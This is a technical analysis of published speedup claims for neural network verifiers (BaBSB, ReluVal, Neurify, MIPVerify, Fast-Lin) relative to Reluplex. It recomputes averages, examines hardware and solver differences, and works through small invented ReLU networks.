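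The speedup does not hold on the other sets. On CollisionDetection, the older tools were already extremely fast, and on TwinStream, BaBSB was one of the two worst methods when Bunel and colleagues tested it in 2020.

### Which part of the method makes it faster

To find out which changes mattered, Bunel and colleagues removed them one at a time. They published these results as curves and described them in words:

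- Replacing smart branching with cuts along the longest side (BaBSB against BaB) accounted for a significant part of the gap.
- Splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs (reluBaB against BaB) made little difference. The main benefit of splitting on inputs was that it allowed them to use the quick bounds for smart branching.
- They credited the rest to rebuilding the relaxation, because reluBaB clearly beat Planet with the same type of split and the same triangles.

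BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose the cut, so the first comparison isolates the effect of that choice. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bunel and colleagues also singled out smart branching as the source of a "substantially faster method", but reported being "somewhat lukewarm" about the work overall.

The speedup of reluBaB over Planet is much harder to attribute to a single cause. Besides rebuilding its triangles, reluBaB samples random points in search of counterexamples, works first on the subproblem with the lowest bound, and uses a different LP solver. Planet does no sampling and reports SAT only after it has fixed the state of every ReLU. When Bunel and colleagues later separated the ACAS Xu results by answer, Planet had not solved a single SAT query, while their own methods were very quick on them. SAT queries are a sizeable share of the set, since Katz and colleagues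 had found 36 in their version. Some of the improvement credited to tighter bounds must therefore come from the search for counterexamples.

### How much of the gap is due to the algorithm

Bunel and colleagues measured how long six methods took per subproblem on their sample of 20 ACAS Xu queries. The last column below is two hours divided by the average time per subproblem.

| Method | Splits on | LP solver | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
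|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | Inputs, smart choice | Gurobi | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| BaB | Inputs, longest side | Gurobi | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | Gurobi | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | GLPK | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| MIPplanet | ReLUs | Gurobi | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | ReLUs | GLPK | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

BaBSB spends about six times as long on each subproblem as Reluplex. If it is 100 times faster overall, it must need about 600 times fewer subproblems. For example, Reluplex can process 24,000 subproblems in two hours, while BaBSB can process about 40 in 72 seconds, a hundredth of that time.

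Smart branching accounts for part of that reduction. On the 20 queries, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB, and each took slightly less time, so it was roughly 12 times faster. The remaining factor of about 8 would come from the other differences between BaB and Reluplex, including the tighter relaxation and the sampling. These figures are approximate because the time per subproblem comes from 20 queries and the factor of 100 comes from all 188.

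The number of subproblems needed to finish a proof depends mostly on the algorithm and very little on the speed of the LP solver. Any correct solver finds the same minimum for a given linear program, so a slower one produces essentially the same search tree but takes longer. The 600-fold reduction therefore comes mostly from the algorithm.

BaBSB spends much of its time on each subproblem solving linear programs, and it used Gurobi, whereas Reluplex used GLPK. The 2018 paper names both solvers, but Bunel and colleagues did not warn about the difference until 2020.

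If GLPK were ten times slower than Gurobi on these problems, BaBSB would take up to 18 seconds per subproblem with GLPK, and its lead over Reluplex would shrink from a factor of 100 to about 10. GLPK would have to be about 100 times slower to remove the lead. Bunel and colleagues reported no runs with the solvers swapped, so the true factor is unknown. The programming language probably put BaBSB at a disadvantage, because Python is usually slower than C++, although the language matters less when most of the time goes into the LP solver.

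Their mixed-integer method, MIPplanet, also used Gurobi, but on ACAS Xu it solved fewer queries than Reluplex did with GLPK. A faster solver was therefore not enough to beat Reluplex on these networks. This is only a partial check, but BaBSB's lead on ACAS Xu is probably real and largely due to its algorithm, though the size of that lead is uncertain, possibly by as much as a factor of ten.

### Better bounds speed up an unchanged solver

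The mixed-integer baseline was itself sensitive to choices that a reader could easily overlook. For a ReLU with input x between l and u, the encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and requires the output z to satisfy

z ≥ 0  
z ≥ x  
z ≤ uδ  
z ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

These constraints force z to be 0 when δ is 0 and to equal x when δ is 1. The encoding is therefore exact for any valid bounds l and u, which affect only the running time.

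They do so because the solver begins by letting δ take fractional values. The third constraint then becomes looser as δ grows and the fourth becomes tighter. The largest z is possible where the two limits meet, at δ = (x − l)/(u − l), which gives

z ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

This is the sloping side of Planet's triangle, so a mixed-integer solver with this encoding starts from the same relaxation as Planet. The tightness of the triangle depends on the bounds l and u.

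Bunel and colleagues compared several variants of the encoding, all with Gurobi. One took its bounds from interval arithmetic instead of Planet's linear programs. Another replaced l and u with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u, as some earlier authors had done. If x lies between −1 and 4, the original encoding limits z to at most 0.8 when x is 0. With the single constant, M is 4 and that limit rises to M/2, or 2.

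On ACAS Xu, the variant with interval bounds was much slower than the others. The variant with a single constant also did worse than the one with separate bounds, though its bounds were only slightly looser. On the shallow CollisionDetection network, the choice of variant mattered more for accuracy, because several returned invalid counterexamples.

MIPplanet, the version in the main comparison, used the tighter bounds and separate constants. It also had Gurobi minimise the output and stop at the first negative value, instead of only checking whether a negative value exists. This was a much stronger baseline than the one in the Reluplex paper, which used a very large M. A speedup over "mixed-integer programming" therefore means little unless the paper also gives the method used to compute the bounds.

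## ReluVal's claim of 200 times faster than Reluplex, and Neurify's after it

Reluplex, Planet and BaBSB all depend on linear programming. In August 2018, Shiqi Wang and four colleagues at Columbia University presented ReluVal, a verifier that doesn't use it. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, they claimed that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. Later that year, the same team claimed that its successor, Neurify, was 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. Both figures come from tests on the ACAS Xu networks. ReluVal and Neurify can use many processor cores at once, while Reluplex uses one.

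### How ReluVal computes its bounds

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it does not account for the inputs that different units share. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* illustrates this with f(x) = 2x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2], although the true range is [0, 1]. ReluVal stores the formulas 2x and x instead of their ranges, so the subtraction leaves x and the bound is exact.

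ReluVal bounds every unit from below and above with two linear formulas in the network's inputs. If a ReLU is active over the whole region, both formulas pass through unchanged. If it is inactive, both become 0. If its input can take either sign, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0 and, if the upper formula can go negative, replaces that one with its largest value, a constant that no longer depends on the inputs.

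Here is an invented network with inputs x and y, each between 1 and 3:

a = max(2x + y, 0)  
b = max(x + y, 0)  
c = max(x − y, 0)  
f = a − b − c

The output always equals the smaller of x and y, so it lies between 1 and 3. Suppose the property is that f is never negative. Interval arithmetic finds that a is at least 3, b at most 6 and c at most 2, so f is at least −5. ReluVal finds a tighter bound because the first two ReLUs are always active, which makes a − b exactly x. The third may be active or inactive, because x − y ranges from −2 to 2, and ReluVal only records that c lies between 0 and 2. So f is at least x − 2, which is at least −1.

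This is still not enough, so ReluVal cuts the region in two at x = 2. In the lower half, x − y is at most 1, so f ≥ x − 1 ≥ 0. In the upper half, c can still reach 2, but x is at least 2, so again f ≥ 0. The proof takes three bounds. After cutting both inputs, interval arithmetic would still give a lower bound of −2 in two of the four quarters.

When a bound is inconclusive, ReluVal runs the network at the midpoint of the region and stops if that point violates the property. Otherwise, it multiplies the width of each input's range by the steepest rate at which the output can change with that input, and splits the range with the largest product. If the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range.

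Wang's team found that the formulas saved 99.99% of the average running time compared with plain interval arithmetic and repeated cuts. That is a factor of about 10,000, so ReluVal would probably have been slower than Reluplex without the formulas. The rule for choosing cuts saved up to 96%, and the check for rising or falling outputs saved about 17%.

### Why this suits networks with five inputs

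The team also proved that ReluVal can make its error as small as needed by cutting the input ranges finely enough. If it divides every input's range into N equal pieces, its worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To reduce the worst-case error tenfold this way, a verifier needs 10⁵ regions for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels.

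In practice ReluVal needs far fewer regions, because it splits only the inputs that most influence the output. This helps less with images, where the output may depend a little on hundreds of pixels. The team tested ReluVal on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units, using 1,000 test images. ReluVal proved that 956 of the predictions could not change if every pixel value moved by at most 1. For changes of up to 2 it proved 721, and for larger changes the number dropped quickly towards zero.

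### The fifteen properties

The claim that ReluVal is 200 times faster than Reluplex comes from comparing the two on the ten properties in the Reluplex paper and five that Wang's team added. The preprint and the conference version give the same times.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (s) | ReluVal (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560.73 | 14,603.27 | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420.40 | 117,243.26 | 1 |
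| 3 | 42 | 35,040.28 | 19,018.90 | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,919.51 | 441.97 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,212.52 | 216.88 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,330.82 | 46.59 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240.29 | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200.01 | 40.41 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,441.97 | 15,639.52 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683.07 | 10.94 | 2,165 |
| 11 | 1 | 4,394.91 | 27.89 | 158 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556.28 | 0.104 | 24,580 |
| 13 | 1 | over 172,800 | 148.21 | over 1,166 |
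| 14 | 2 | over 172,810.86 | 288.98 | over 598 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328.26 | 876.80 | 36 |

ReluVal was faster on every property, but only by 5% on property 2. The property 2 result covers 34 networks instead of 36 because the team left out two on which Reluplex had returned false counterexamples. Nearly all of the property 2 queries are SAT. ReluVal tests only one point per region, so it may have to split regions many times before it finds a counterexample, which could explain the narrow margin.

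"Over" marks the four properties on which Reluplex timed out. The time limit was 24 hours for property 7, 48 hours for property 13, and probably much shorter for property 1. In 2017 Reluplex failed on four of the 45 networks for property 1 and took 394,517 seconds on the rest. Four 24-hour runs would have added 345,600 seconds, bringing the total far above the 443,561 in the table.

Property 8 may be a fifth timeout. Its time in the new tests is almost exactly 12 hours, while Katz and colleagues reported 40,102 seconds. Reluplex ran 12% to 24% slower in the new tests on the six properties it finished both times with the same number of networks. At that pace, it would have needed between 45,000 and 50,000 seconds on property 8, which is more than 12 hours (43,200 seconds).

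The team also wrote in the abstract that within four hours ReluVal verified a property on which Reluplex timed out after more than five days. The only Reluplex time in the table longer than five days is for Property 1, and it is a total over 45 networks, with an average of 2.7 hours on each. Going by this table, no single run lasted five days, though a reader of the abstract would naturally assume that one did.

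### Where the figure of 200 comes from

Wang's team reported a speedup of "200 times on average" in the abstract, but wrote in the evaluation section that "on average, ReluVal achieves up to 200× speedup". "Up to" implies a maximum, and the maximum speedup in the table is 24,580×. The team did not explain how it calculated the 200× figure.

The figures below summarize the published times. Unfinished Reluplex runs are counted as taking the time they ran before being stopped, so every figure is a lower bound.

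| Summary, recomputed | All 15 properties | The 10 from the Reluplex paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of total times | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Median | 107 | 31 |
| Geometric mean | 120 | 52 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2,300 | 815 |
| Arithmetic mean, weighted by number of networks | 216 | 64 |

None of the first four summaries is close to 200 in either column. The last row weights each property's speedup by the number of networks the property covers, so property 1 counts 45 times and property 6 once. This gives 216, which the team could have rounded to 200. The match may be a coincidence, but Neurify's results offer a second test of this explanation.

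If this is the right explanation, the average depends heavily on property 12, which accounts for one of the 176 network and property pairs but 65% of the weighted sum. Without it, the weighted average is 77. ReluVal took 0.104 seconds on property 12. If it had taken one second, the unweighted mean of all fifteen speedups would have dropped from 2,300 to about 840.

The ratio of total times has the opposite problem. Property 2 accounts for 66% of ReluVal's total time and has a speedup of 1, which lowers the ratio to 8.5. This ratio is the most useful figure for someone who has to check all 176 pairs one after another. The median of 107 is more informative for a single query, although the speedups range from 1 to over 24,000.

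The five added properties raise every summary figure in the table. The ten older properties are the more neutral test because another group selected them, though this doesn't mean that the team chose the five new ones to raise the figures.

### Sixteen cores against one

Wang's team appears to have rerun Reluplex instead of copying its published times. One preprint version of *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* states that the team copied the Reluplex source code to its own machine and ran both tools on the same hardware. The conference version omits this sentence, but the reported Reluplex times support it because they all differ from those Katz and colleagues published. The rerun matters most on property 2, where Reluplex would have been faster than ReluVal if the team had used the 2017 total of 82,882 seconds for 36 networks.

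ReluVal and Reluplex ran on the same machine but may not have used the same number of cores. ReluVal can hand different regions to different threads, which the team presented as an advantage over Reluplex. The evaluation section gives neither the number of threads ReluVal used nor whether the times are elapsed time or total processor time. The abstract's reference to finishing within four hours "on a single 8-core machine" suggests elapsed time.

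Even the number of cores is uncertain. The abstract mentions 8, but the setup description lists a Linux server with 16 cores and 256 GB of memory. Many 8-core processors appear to the operating system as 16 cores, so both figures may describe the same machine.

If ReluVal kept 16 full cores busy throughout, it would have taken 16 times as long on one core, and each speedup would shrink by a factor of 16. The claimed 200 would become 12.5 and the median 6.7. The ratio of totals would drop to 0.53, so ReluVal would have taken almost twice as long as Reluplex over the whole set, although it would still have been faster on at least eleven of the fifteen properties.

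Dividing by 16 probably overcorrects for the use of 16 threads. The team found that most threads often sat idle while a few slow ones finished, because some regions need many more cuts than others. They wrote a scheduler to move work between threads, but no scheduler removes all of the waiting. A run of 0.104 seconds also leaves little time to share out work. SAT queries are the exception, because 16 threads searching different regions may find a counterexample more than 16 times sooner than one thread that starts in the wrong place.

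Whether to make this correction depends on how the verifier is used. For one urgent query on a 16-core server, elapsed time is the right measure, because ReluVal uses all 16 cores and Reluplex uses only one. For a long list of queries, the correction makes sense, because an engineer could run 16 copies of Reluplex at once, each on a different network. Most of this test set is such a list, since Properties 1 to 4 make up 163 of the 176 pairs. The paper's times combine the speedup from the algorithm with the speedup from the extra cores. A single-threaded run of ReluVal would have separated the two.

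### How Neurify tightens the bounds

ReluVal loses most of its accuracy at undecided ReLUs, where it replaces a formula with a constant. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, presented Neurify, which keeps a formula there as well. If the input to a ReLU is a formula e that ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), Neurify bounds the output z by two parallel lines:

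z ≥ u·e / (u − l)  
z ≤ u(e − l) / (u − l)

The upper line is the sloping side of Planet's triangle. Neurify can use it without a linear program because it only carries the formula forward to the next layer. The largest error is −ul / (u − l), compared with u for ReluVal's constant.

In the invented network above, x − y ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line is c ≤ (x − y)/2 + 1. The largest error for that unit drops from 2 to 1. Since a − b is x, the output is at least (x + y)/2 − 1, which is never negative because x and y are both at least 1. Neurify would prove the property with its first bound, while ReluVal needed three bounds.

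If the bound is still too loose, Neurify splits on a ReLU instead of an input. A poster by Wang and colleagues shows how, with two inputs between 0 and 1:

p = max(x + 4y, 0)  
q = max(2x − 3y, 0)  
f = p + q

The property is that f never exceeds 5.5. The first ReLU's input is never negative. The second ReLU, q, is undecided because its input lies between −3 and 2. Neurify's upper line gives f ≤ 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2, which can reach 5.8, so this bound doesn't prove the property. Neurify then splits on q. If q is inactive, f equals x + 4y and is at most 5. If q is active, f equals 3x + y and is at most 4. The property holds in both cases.

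On larger networks, Neurify passes each case to lp_solve, an open-source LP solver. Neurify splits first on the undecided ReLUs that have the most influence on the output. When the solver returns a possible counterexample, Neurify checks it on the real network, because the relaxation may have produced a false one. If the counterexample is false, Neurify splits on another ReLU. Like ReluVal, Neurify spreads this work over several threads.

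### Neurify's claims of 5,000 and 20

Wang and colleagues claimed in the introduction that Neurify was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex and 20 times faster than ReluVal. In the experiments section, they gave the speedup over Reluplex as "up to" 5,000 times, but still gave the one over ReluVal as an average. They ran Neurify on the same fifteen ACAS Xu properties. Their times for Reluplex and ReluVal match those in the earlier paper exactly, so Wang and colleagues must have copied them.

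The published times give these summaries:

| Summary, recomputed | Neurify over Reluplex | Neurify over ReluVal |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 5,000 | 20 |
| Ratio of total times | 78 | 9.2 |
| Median | 1,086 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 1,200 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 14,200 | 15.7 |
| Arithmetic mean, weighted by number of networks | 1,570 | 20.0 |
| Largest | 148,872 | 45 |

The weighted mean gives a speedup of 20 over ReluVal, which matches Neurify's claim. Together with the 216 found earlier, this makes it fairly likely that the team averaged its speedups this way. But the weighted mean over Reluplex is 1,570, less than a third of the claimed 5,000, and none of the other summaries gives 5,000 either. The 5,000 cannot be a maximum, because the speedup on property 6, the largest, is about thirty times higher. Reluplex took 61 hours on that property and Neurify took 1.48 seconds.

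Neurify was slower than ReluVal only on property 12, by less than 0.03 seconds, and it was at least seven times faster on twelve of the fifteen properties. Property 2 again took the longest, at 16,492 seconds, or 85% of Neurify's total time.

Neurify ran on a Linux server with 8 cores and 256 GB of memory. If ReluVal's times came from a machine with 16 full cores, the comparison favoured ReluVal, and Neurify's true improvement over it is larger. Against Reluplex, the worst-case correction for 8 cores would reduce Neurify's median speedup from 1,086 to 136 and the ratio of totals from 78 to about 10. Neurify would still be faster than Reluplex over the whole set, but ReluVal would not be under its own worst-case correction.

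### Larger networks

Wang and colleagues also claimed that Neurify could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. They tested it with a limit of one hour per property on nine kinds of network:

- The ACAS Xu networks, on which it settled all 178 queries.
- Three fully connected MNIST networks, the smallest with 48 ReLUs and the largest with two layers of 512, and a convolutional one with 4,804 ReLUs, on which many runs timed out.
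- Three networks that detect malicious Android apps, with 545,334 inputs but at most 400 ReLUs.
- A network that steers a car from camera images, with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs.

For the car, the property was that a change to the image should not move the steering angle by 30 degrees or more. Neurify proved 80 of these queries, found counterexamples to 82 and timed out on 58. The results depended strongly on the size of the change. When every pixel value could move by at most 1, Neurify proved the property for five of ten images. With a limit of 2, it proved the property for one image, found counterexamples for two and left seven undecided. With a limit of 10, it found a counterexample for every image. Neurify can therefore sometimes prove or refute a property of a network this size, but these results include no comparison with another verifier.

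The Neurify paper compares the tool with ReluVal and Reluplex only on ACAS Xu and the three fully connected MNIST networks. The MNIST test used 50 random images per property and a limit of 20 minutes. Neurify settled the most queries, and ReluVal always timed out once pixel values could change by 5 or more. The paper plots the share of MNIST queries each tool settled but gives no running times, so readers can't calculate a speedup from this test. The speedup figures of 5,000 and 20 apply only to ACAS Xu.

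Wang and colleagues also tested the two changes one at a time on the MNIST networks. They first added Neurify's relaxation to ReluVal and kept its input cuts. With 100 images and a ten-minute limit for each, this version settled 15% more cases on average than the original. Replacing the input cuts with ReLU splits settled up to 65% more than that. With 784 inputs, the choice of what to split mattered more than the tighter bounds, as one would expect from the number of regions.

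Wang and colleagues did not time Planet for either paper. They wrote that it estimates the range of each ReLU by interval arithmetic alone, which overlooks the linear programs that Ehlers used to tighten those ranges. They did not run BaBSB either, although Bunel and colleagues presented it at the same conference as Neurify in December 2018. On the ACAS Xu networks, Neurify was claimed to be 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, and BaBSB 100 times faster. These figures do not show whether Neurify was faster than BaBSB, because the first is an unexplained average from an 8-core server, with Reluplex times of up to 61 hours on a single network, and the second comes from one core with a two-hour limit.

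## Claims against Reluplex on MNIST: exact integer programming and fast approximate bounds

Most of the speedups described so far were measured on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. Two further claims against Reluplex concern MNIST digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, presented MIPVerify, a complete verifier built around a mixed-integer solver, which they claimed was "two to three orders of magnitude quicker than the state-of-the-art", meaning Reluplex. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, presented two incomplete methods, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, which they claimed were more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

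Both claims rely on the same Reluplex runs, which Weng and colleagues made on two very small networks. The MIPVerify paper first appeared in November 2017, but its comparison with Reluplex must come from a later revision because it uses these 2018 running times.

### The Reluplex runs behind both claims

The two groups timed the search for an image's minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image as a chosen wrong digit. In the tests with Reluplex, they measured size as the largest change to any one pixel, as a fraction of the range from black to white. A verifier that answers yes or no can find the minimum by repeated queries. If it finds a counterexample at one size (SAT), it tries a smaller size, and if it proves that none exists (UNSAT), it tries a larger one. The search closes in on the border between SAT and UNSAT, where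 queries are usually hardest.

Weng and colleagues used a two-layer and a three-layer network with 20 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They count the output as a layer, so the networks should have 20 and 40 ReLUs in total. Tjeng and colleagues use the same names but count only hidden layers, which would give totals of 40 and 60. Either way, the networks are far smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

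Reluplex averaged between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image on the two-layer network and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours on the three-layer network, depending on the wrong digit chosen. Each average covers 100 test images, and there were three choices of wrong digit, so the three-layer runs total about 120 days of processor time. Weng and colleagues did not mention a time limit or any unfinished runs. They found Reluplex feasible on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons, and noted that their networks had many more inputs than those in the Reluplex paper.

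### How MIPVerify shrinks the integer program

MIPVerify uses the "big-M" encoding described earlier, with one yes/no variable for each ReLU. It replaces the single large constant with the bounds l and u on each ReLU's input. Bunel and colleagues took the encoding for their mixed-integer baseline from the first version of the MIPVerify work. MIPVerify's main advance is the preprocessing it does before the solver starts.

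MIPVerify omits the yes/no variable for any ReLU whose bounds show that it is always active or always inactive. Each omitted variable halves the number of combinations the solver may have to consider.

MIPVerify needs tight bounds to settle many ReLUs, but these take time to compute. It therefore tightens bounds progressively, first using interval arithmetic, which is quick, and then solving linear programs only for the ReLUs that are still undecided. It never uses linear programs for the first layer, because the pixels vary independently and interval arithmetic already gives the best possible bounds.

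Here is an invented network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers:

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)  
b = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)  
c = max(a + b + 1, 0)  
d = max(a − b + 0.7, 0)  
e = max(a − b − 1, 0)

In the first layer, a is always active and b is undecided, since x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. In the second layer, interval arithmetic shows that the input to c is at least 1, so c is active and needs no tighter bound. The same method gives a lower bound of −0.3 for d, which leaves it undecided. A linear program that uses Planet's triangle for b raises that bound to 0.2, so d is active too. For e, the linear program gives a range from −1.5 to 1, so e stays undecided. The solver therefore receives two yes/no variables instead of five, which allow at most 4 combinations instead of 32.

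Tjeng and colleagues treated the output layer similarly. If the highest possible score for "7" is below the lowest possible score for "3", the network can never classify an input in that region as "7", so MIPVerify drops "7" from the problem.

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) improved the encoding with an "ideal" formulation of a single ReLU, whose relaxation is as tight as possible. It still uses one yes/no variable per ReLU, but needs an exponential number of inequality constraints.

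### What "two to three orders of magnitude" compares

Tjeng and colleagues copied Reluplex's times instead of running it themselves. They tried to match the original set-up by using the same network weights, images and target digits, and a single thread. They also removed their usual limit of 20 minutes per image, so MIPVerify ran until it found the exact minimum. Both tools therefore solved the same problem, and MIPVerify's average time includes no timeouts.

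The MIPVerify paper plots its times but doesn't list them. Reluplex took 11.6 hours on the three-layer network with a random target digit, so a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude would mean MIPVerify took between 42 seconds and 7 minutes.

MIPVerify ran on a virtual machine with 2.2 GHz Xeon processors, and Reluplex ran on a 2.0 GHz Xeon. This difference is too small to explain much of a 100-fold speedup.

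The solver could explain more of MIPVerify's lead over Reluplex, because MIPVerify used Gurobi and Reluplex uses GLPK. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify with three solvers on a larger network. It averaged 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 18.9 with Cbc, an open-source solver, and 35.8 with GLPK. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of the images, so its true average is higher. If GLPK slowed MIPVerify by a factor of ten on the small networks too, its lead over Reluplex would shrink to between one and two orders of magnitude.

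The solver test is only a rough guide to how much Gurobi would speed up Reluplex. In that test, GLPK handled the branching as well as the linear programs, but Reluplex does its own branching, so the speedup might be much less than tenfold. MIPVerify would probably still be faster than Reluplex on these two networks if both used the same solver, though neither group tested this.

### The part that robust training plays

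Weng and colleagues had trained the two small networks without trying to make them robust, so the speedup over Reluplex does not depend on robust training. The evidence for the claim that MIPVerify can handle thousands of ReLUs, however, comes from networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs.

Tjeng and colleagues tested whether any change of at most ε to each pixel could make these networks misclassify a given image. The table gives their results for ε = 0.1, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the network's worst-case loss, and adversarial training uses misclassified examples found by an attack.

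| Network | ReLUs | Training | Mean time (s) | Mean subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 4,804 | certified, linear-program bound | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Small convolutional | 4,804 | adversarial | 136 | 750 |
| Large convolutional | 48,064 | certified, linear-program bound | 46 | 8.2 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 400 | adversarial | 3.7 | 87 |
| One hidden layer of 500 | 500 | certified, semidefinite bound | 312 | 4,641 |

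The first two rows show the effect of training most clearly. With the same architecture and perturbation size, MIPVerify took 39 times longer on the network with adversarial training. The last row shows that the number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty, since MIPVerify took about 90 times longer on a network with 500 ReLUs than on one with 4,804.

Certified training with a linear-program bound favors networks with tight bounds, which MIPVerify needs to determine in advance whether ReLUs are active or inactive. On a small convolutional network trained this way for ε = 0.2, on average only 116 of the 4,804 ReLUs remained undecided and MIPVerify had also ruled out 5.8 of the nine incorrect digits. At ε = 0.1, it needed no branching on more than 95% of the images.

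Tjeng and colleagues also ran the same verifier on altered versions of the 500-unit network. They first set 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, choosing those already closest to zero. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%, while the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. With 90% of the first layer's weights at zero, the mean time fell to 22 seconds, 14 times faster than on the original network, but the test error rose to 4.93%. When two verifiers are compared on different networks, a speedup of this size could easily come from the networks rather than the verifiers.

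The paper also reports ablation tests, which remove parts of a method to measure what each contributes. According to Tjeng and colleagues, their optimisations improved solve times by several orders of magnitude over a naive mixed-integer approach. That baseline is not Reluplex, so the gain is weak evidence of how large the lead over Reluplex is. Skipping ReLUs that cannot change state helps only if there are many of them, which robust training makes more likely.

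There is less evidence on ordinary networks of moderate size. The first version of the paper reports times for finding the minimum distortion on a network with three hidden layers and no robust training. The solver minimised the sum of the changes over all pixels. Over 90 pairs of image and target digit, the median time was 19 minutes, the mean 51 minutes and the longest nearly 11 hours. When the changes could only blur the image, the median on the same network fell to 4.9 seconds. Blurring has 24 adjustable numbers instead of 784 and confines each pixel to values already found nearby, so the bounds are much tighter.

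These results help explain why a mixed-integer solver can beat Reluplex on MNIST but solved fewer ACAS Xu queries than Reluplex in tests by Bunel and colleagues. ACAS Xu properties often cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, which probably leave more ReLUs undecided than a small change to an image does.

### How Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip find a safe size of change

Fast-Lin returns a lower bound on the minimum distortion, meaning a size of change that it can prove harmless. The true minimum may be much larger.

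Fast-Lin bounds each undecided ReLU with the same two parallel lines that Neurify used later in 2018. It carries these bounds through the network to get linear lower and upper bounds on the output. The smallest value of a linear function over a range of inputs has a closed form, so Fast-Lin does not need an LP solver.

Take an invented network whose output is the margin between the right digit and a wrong one:

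g = 3 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The original image is the point (0, 0), where the margin is 3. If each input changes by at most ε, both ReLUs have inputs between −2ε and 2ε, and their upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Subtracting both from 3 gives g ≥ 3 − x₁ − 2ε, which is at least 3 − 3ε. The margin stays positive when ε is below 1, so Fast-Lin certifies a distortion of 1.

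The exact answer is 1.5. When x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, both ReLUs are active and sum to 2x₁. In every case their sum is at most 2ε, so g is at least 3 − 2ε. The parallel lines overestimate the sum because they bound each ReLU separately. A linear program with Planet's triangles also bounds each ReLU separately, and it too certifies 1. A verifier that branches on the ReLUs finds 1.5.

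In a real network the bounds l and u depend on ε in a complicated way, so Fast-Lin finds the largest ε it can certify by repeated halving, in at most 15 steps. Weng and colleagues noted that their rule for computing bounds is the same one Kolter and Wong had derived from the dual of a linear program. BaBSB uses this quick bound only to rank possible cuts, whereas Fast-Lin returns it as its final answer.

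Fast-Lip divides the margin at the original image by an upper bound on how fast the margin can shrink. In the example, the margin can fall by at most 2 for each unit of change in x₁ and by at most 1 for each unit in x₂. If both inputs may change by ε, the margin can fall by at most 3ε, so Fast-Lip also certifies ε = 1. On deeper networks, it usually certifies a smaller radius than Fast-Lin because more ReLUs are undecided in the later layers and Fast-Lip uses the worst case for each one.

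### The claims of 10,000 and 14,000

Weng and colleagues ran each method on a single core of the same type of processor and published both the times and the bounds. The last two columns below are ratios of their published averages.

| Network | Target digit | Reluplex | Fast-Lin | Ratio of times | Exact minimum ÷ Fast-Lin's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | second most likely | 134 s | 3.09 ms | 43,000 | 2.2 |
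| Two-layer | random | 38 s | 3.25 ms | 12,000 | 2.5 |
| Two-layer | least likely | 360 s | 3.37 ms | 107,000 | 2.6 |
| Three-layer | second most likely | 4.7 h | 5.58 ms | 3.0 million | 2.7 |
| Three-layer | random | 11.6 h | 6.12 ms | 6.8 million | 3.0 |
| Three-layer | least likely | 12.6 h | 6.62 ms | 6.9 million | 3.4 |

The claim "more than 10,000 times faster" is conservative for Fast-Lin. Its speedups in the table range from 12,000 to nearly 7 million times, so an "up to" claim could have used a much larger number. Fast-Lip's speedup is below 10,000 in one case, at about 6,900 times on the two-layer network with a random target.

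The stated gap of "2-3X" between the bounds and the exact minimum is slightly too low. The gap reaches 3.4 in the last row, and for Fast-Lip alone it is between 4.5 and 5.3 on the three-layer network. It also grows with network depth, which matters because fast methods are meant for networks that Reluplex cannot handle.

The second claim compares Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip with linear programming methods that also return lower bounds. In the abstract, Weng and colleagues report a speedup of 33 to 14,000 times "for larger networks", but the upper figure comes from the three-layer network with 20 units per layer. On a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, the speedups range from 33 to 3,305 times.

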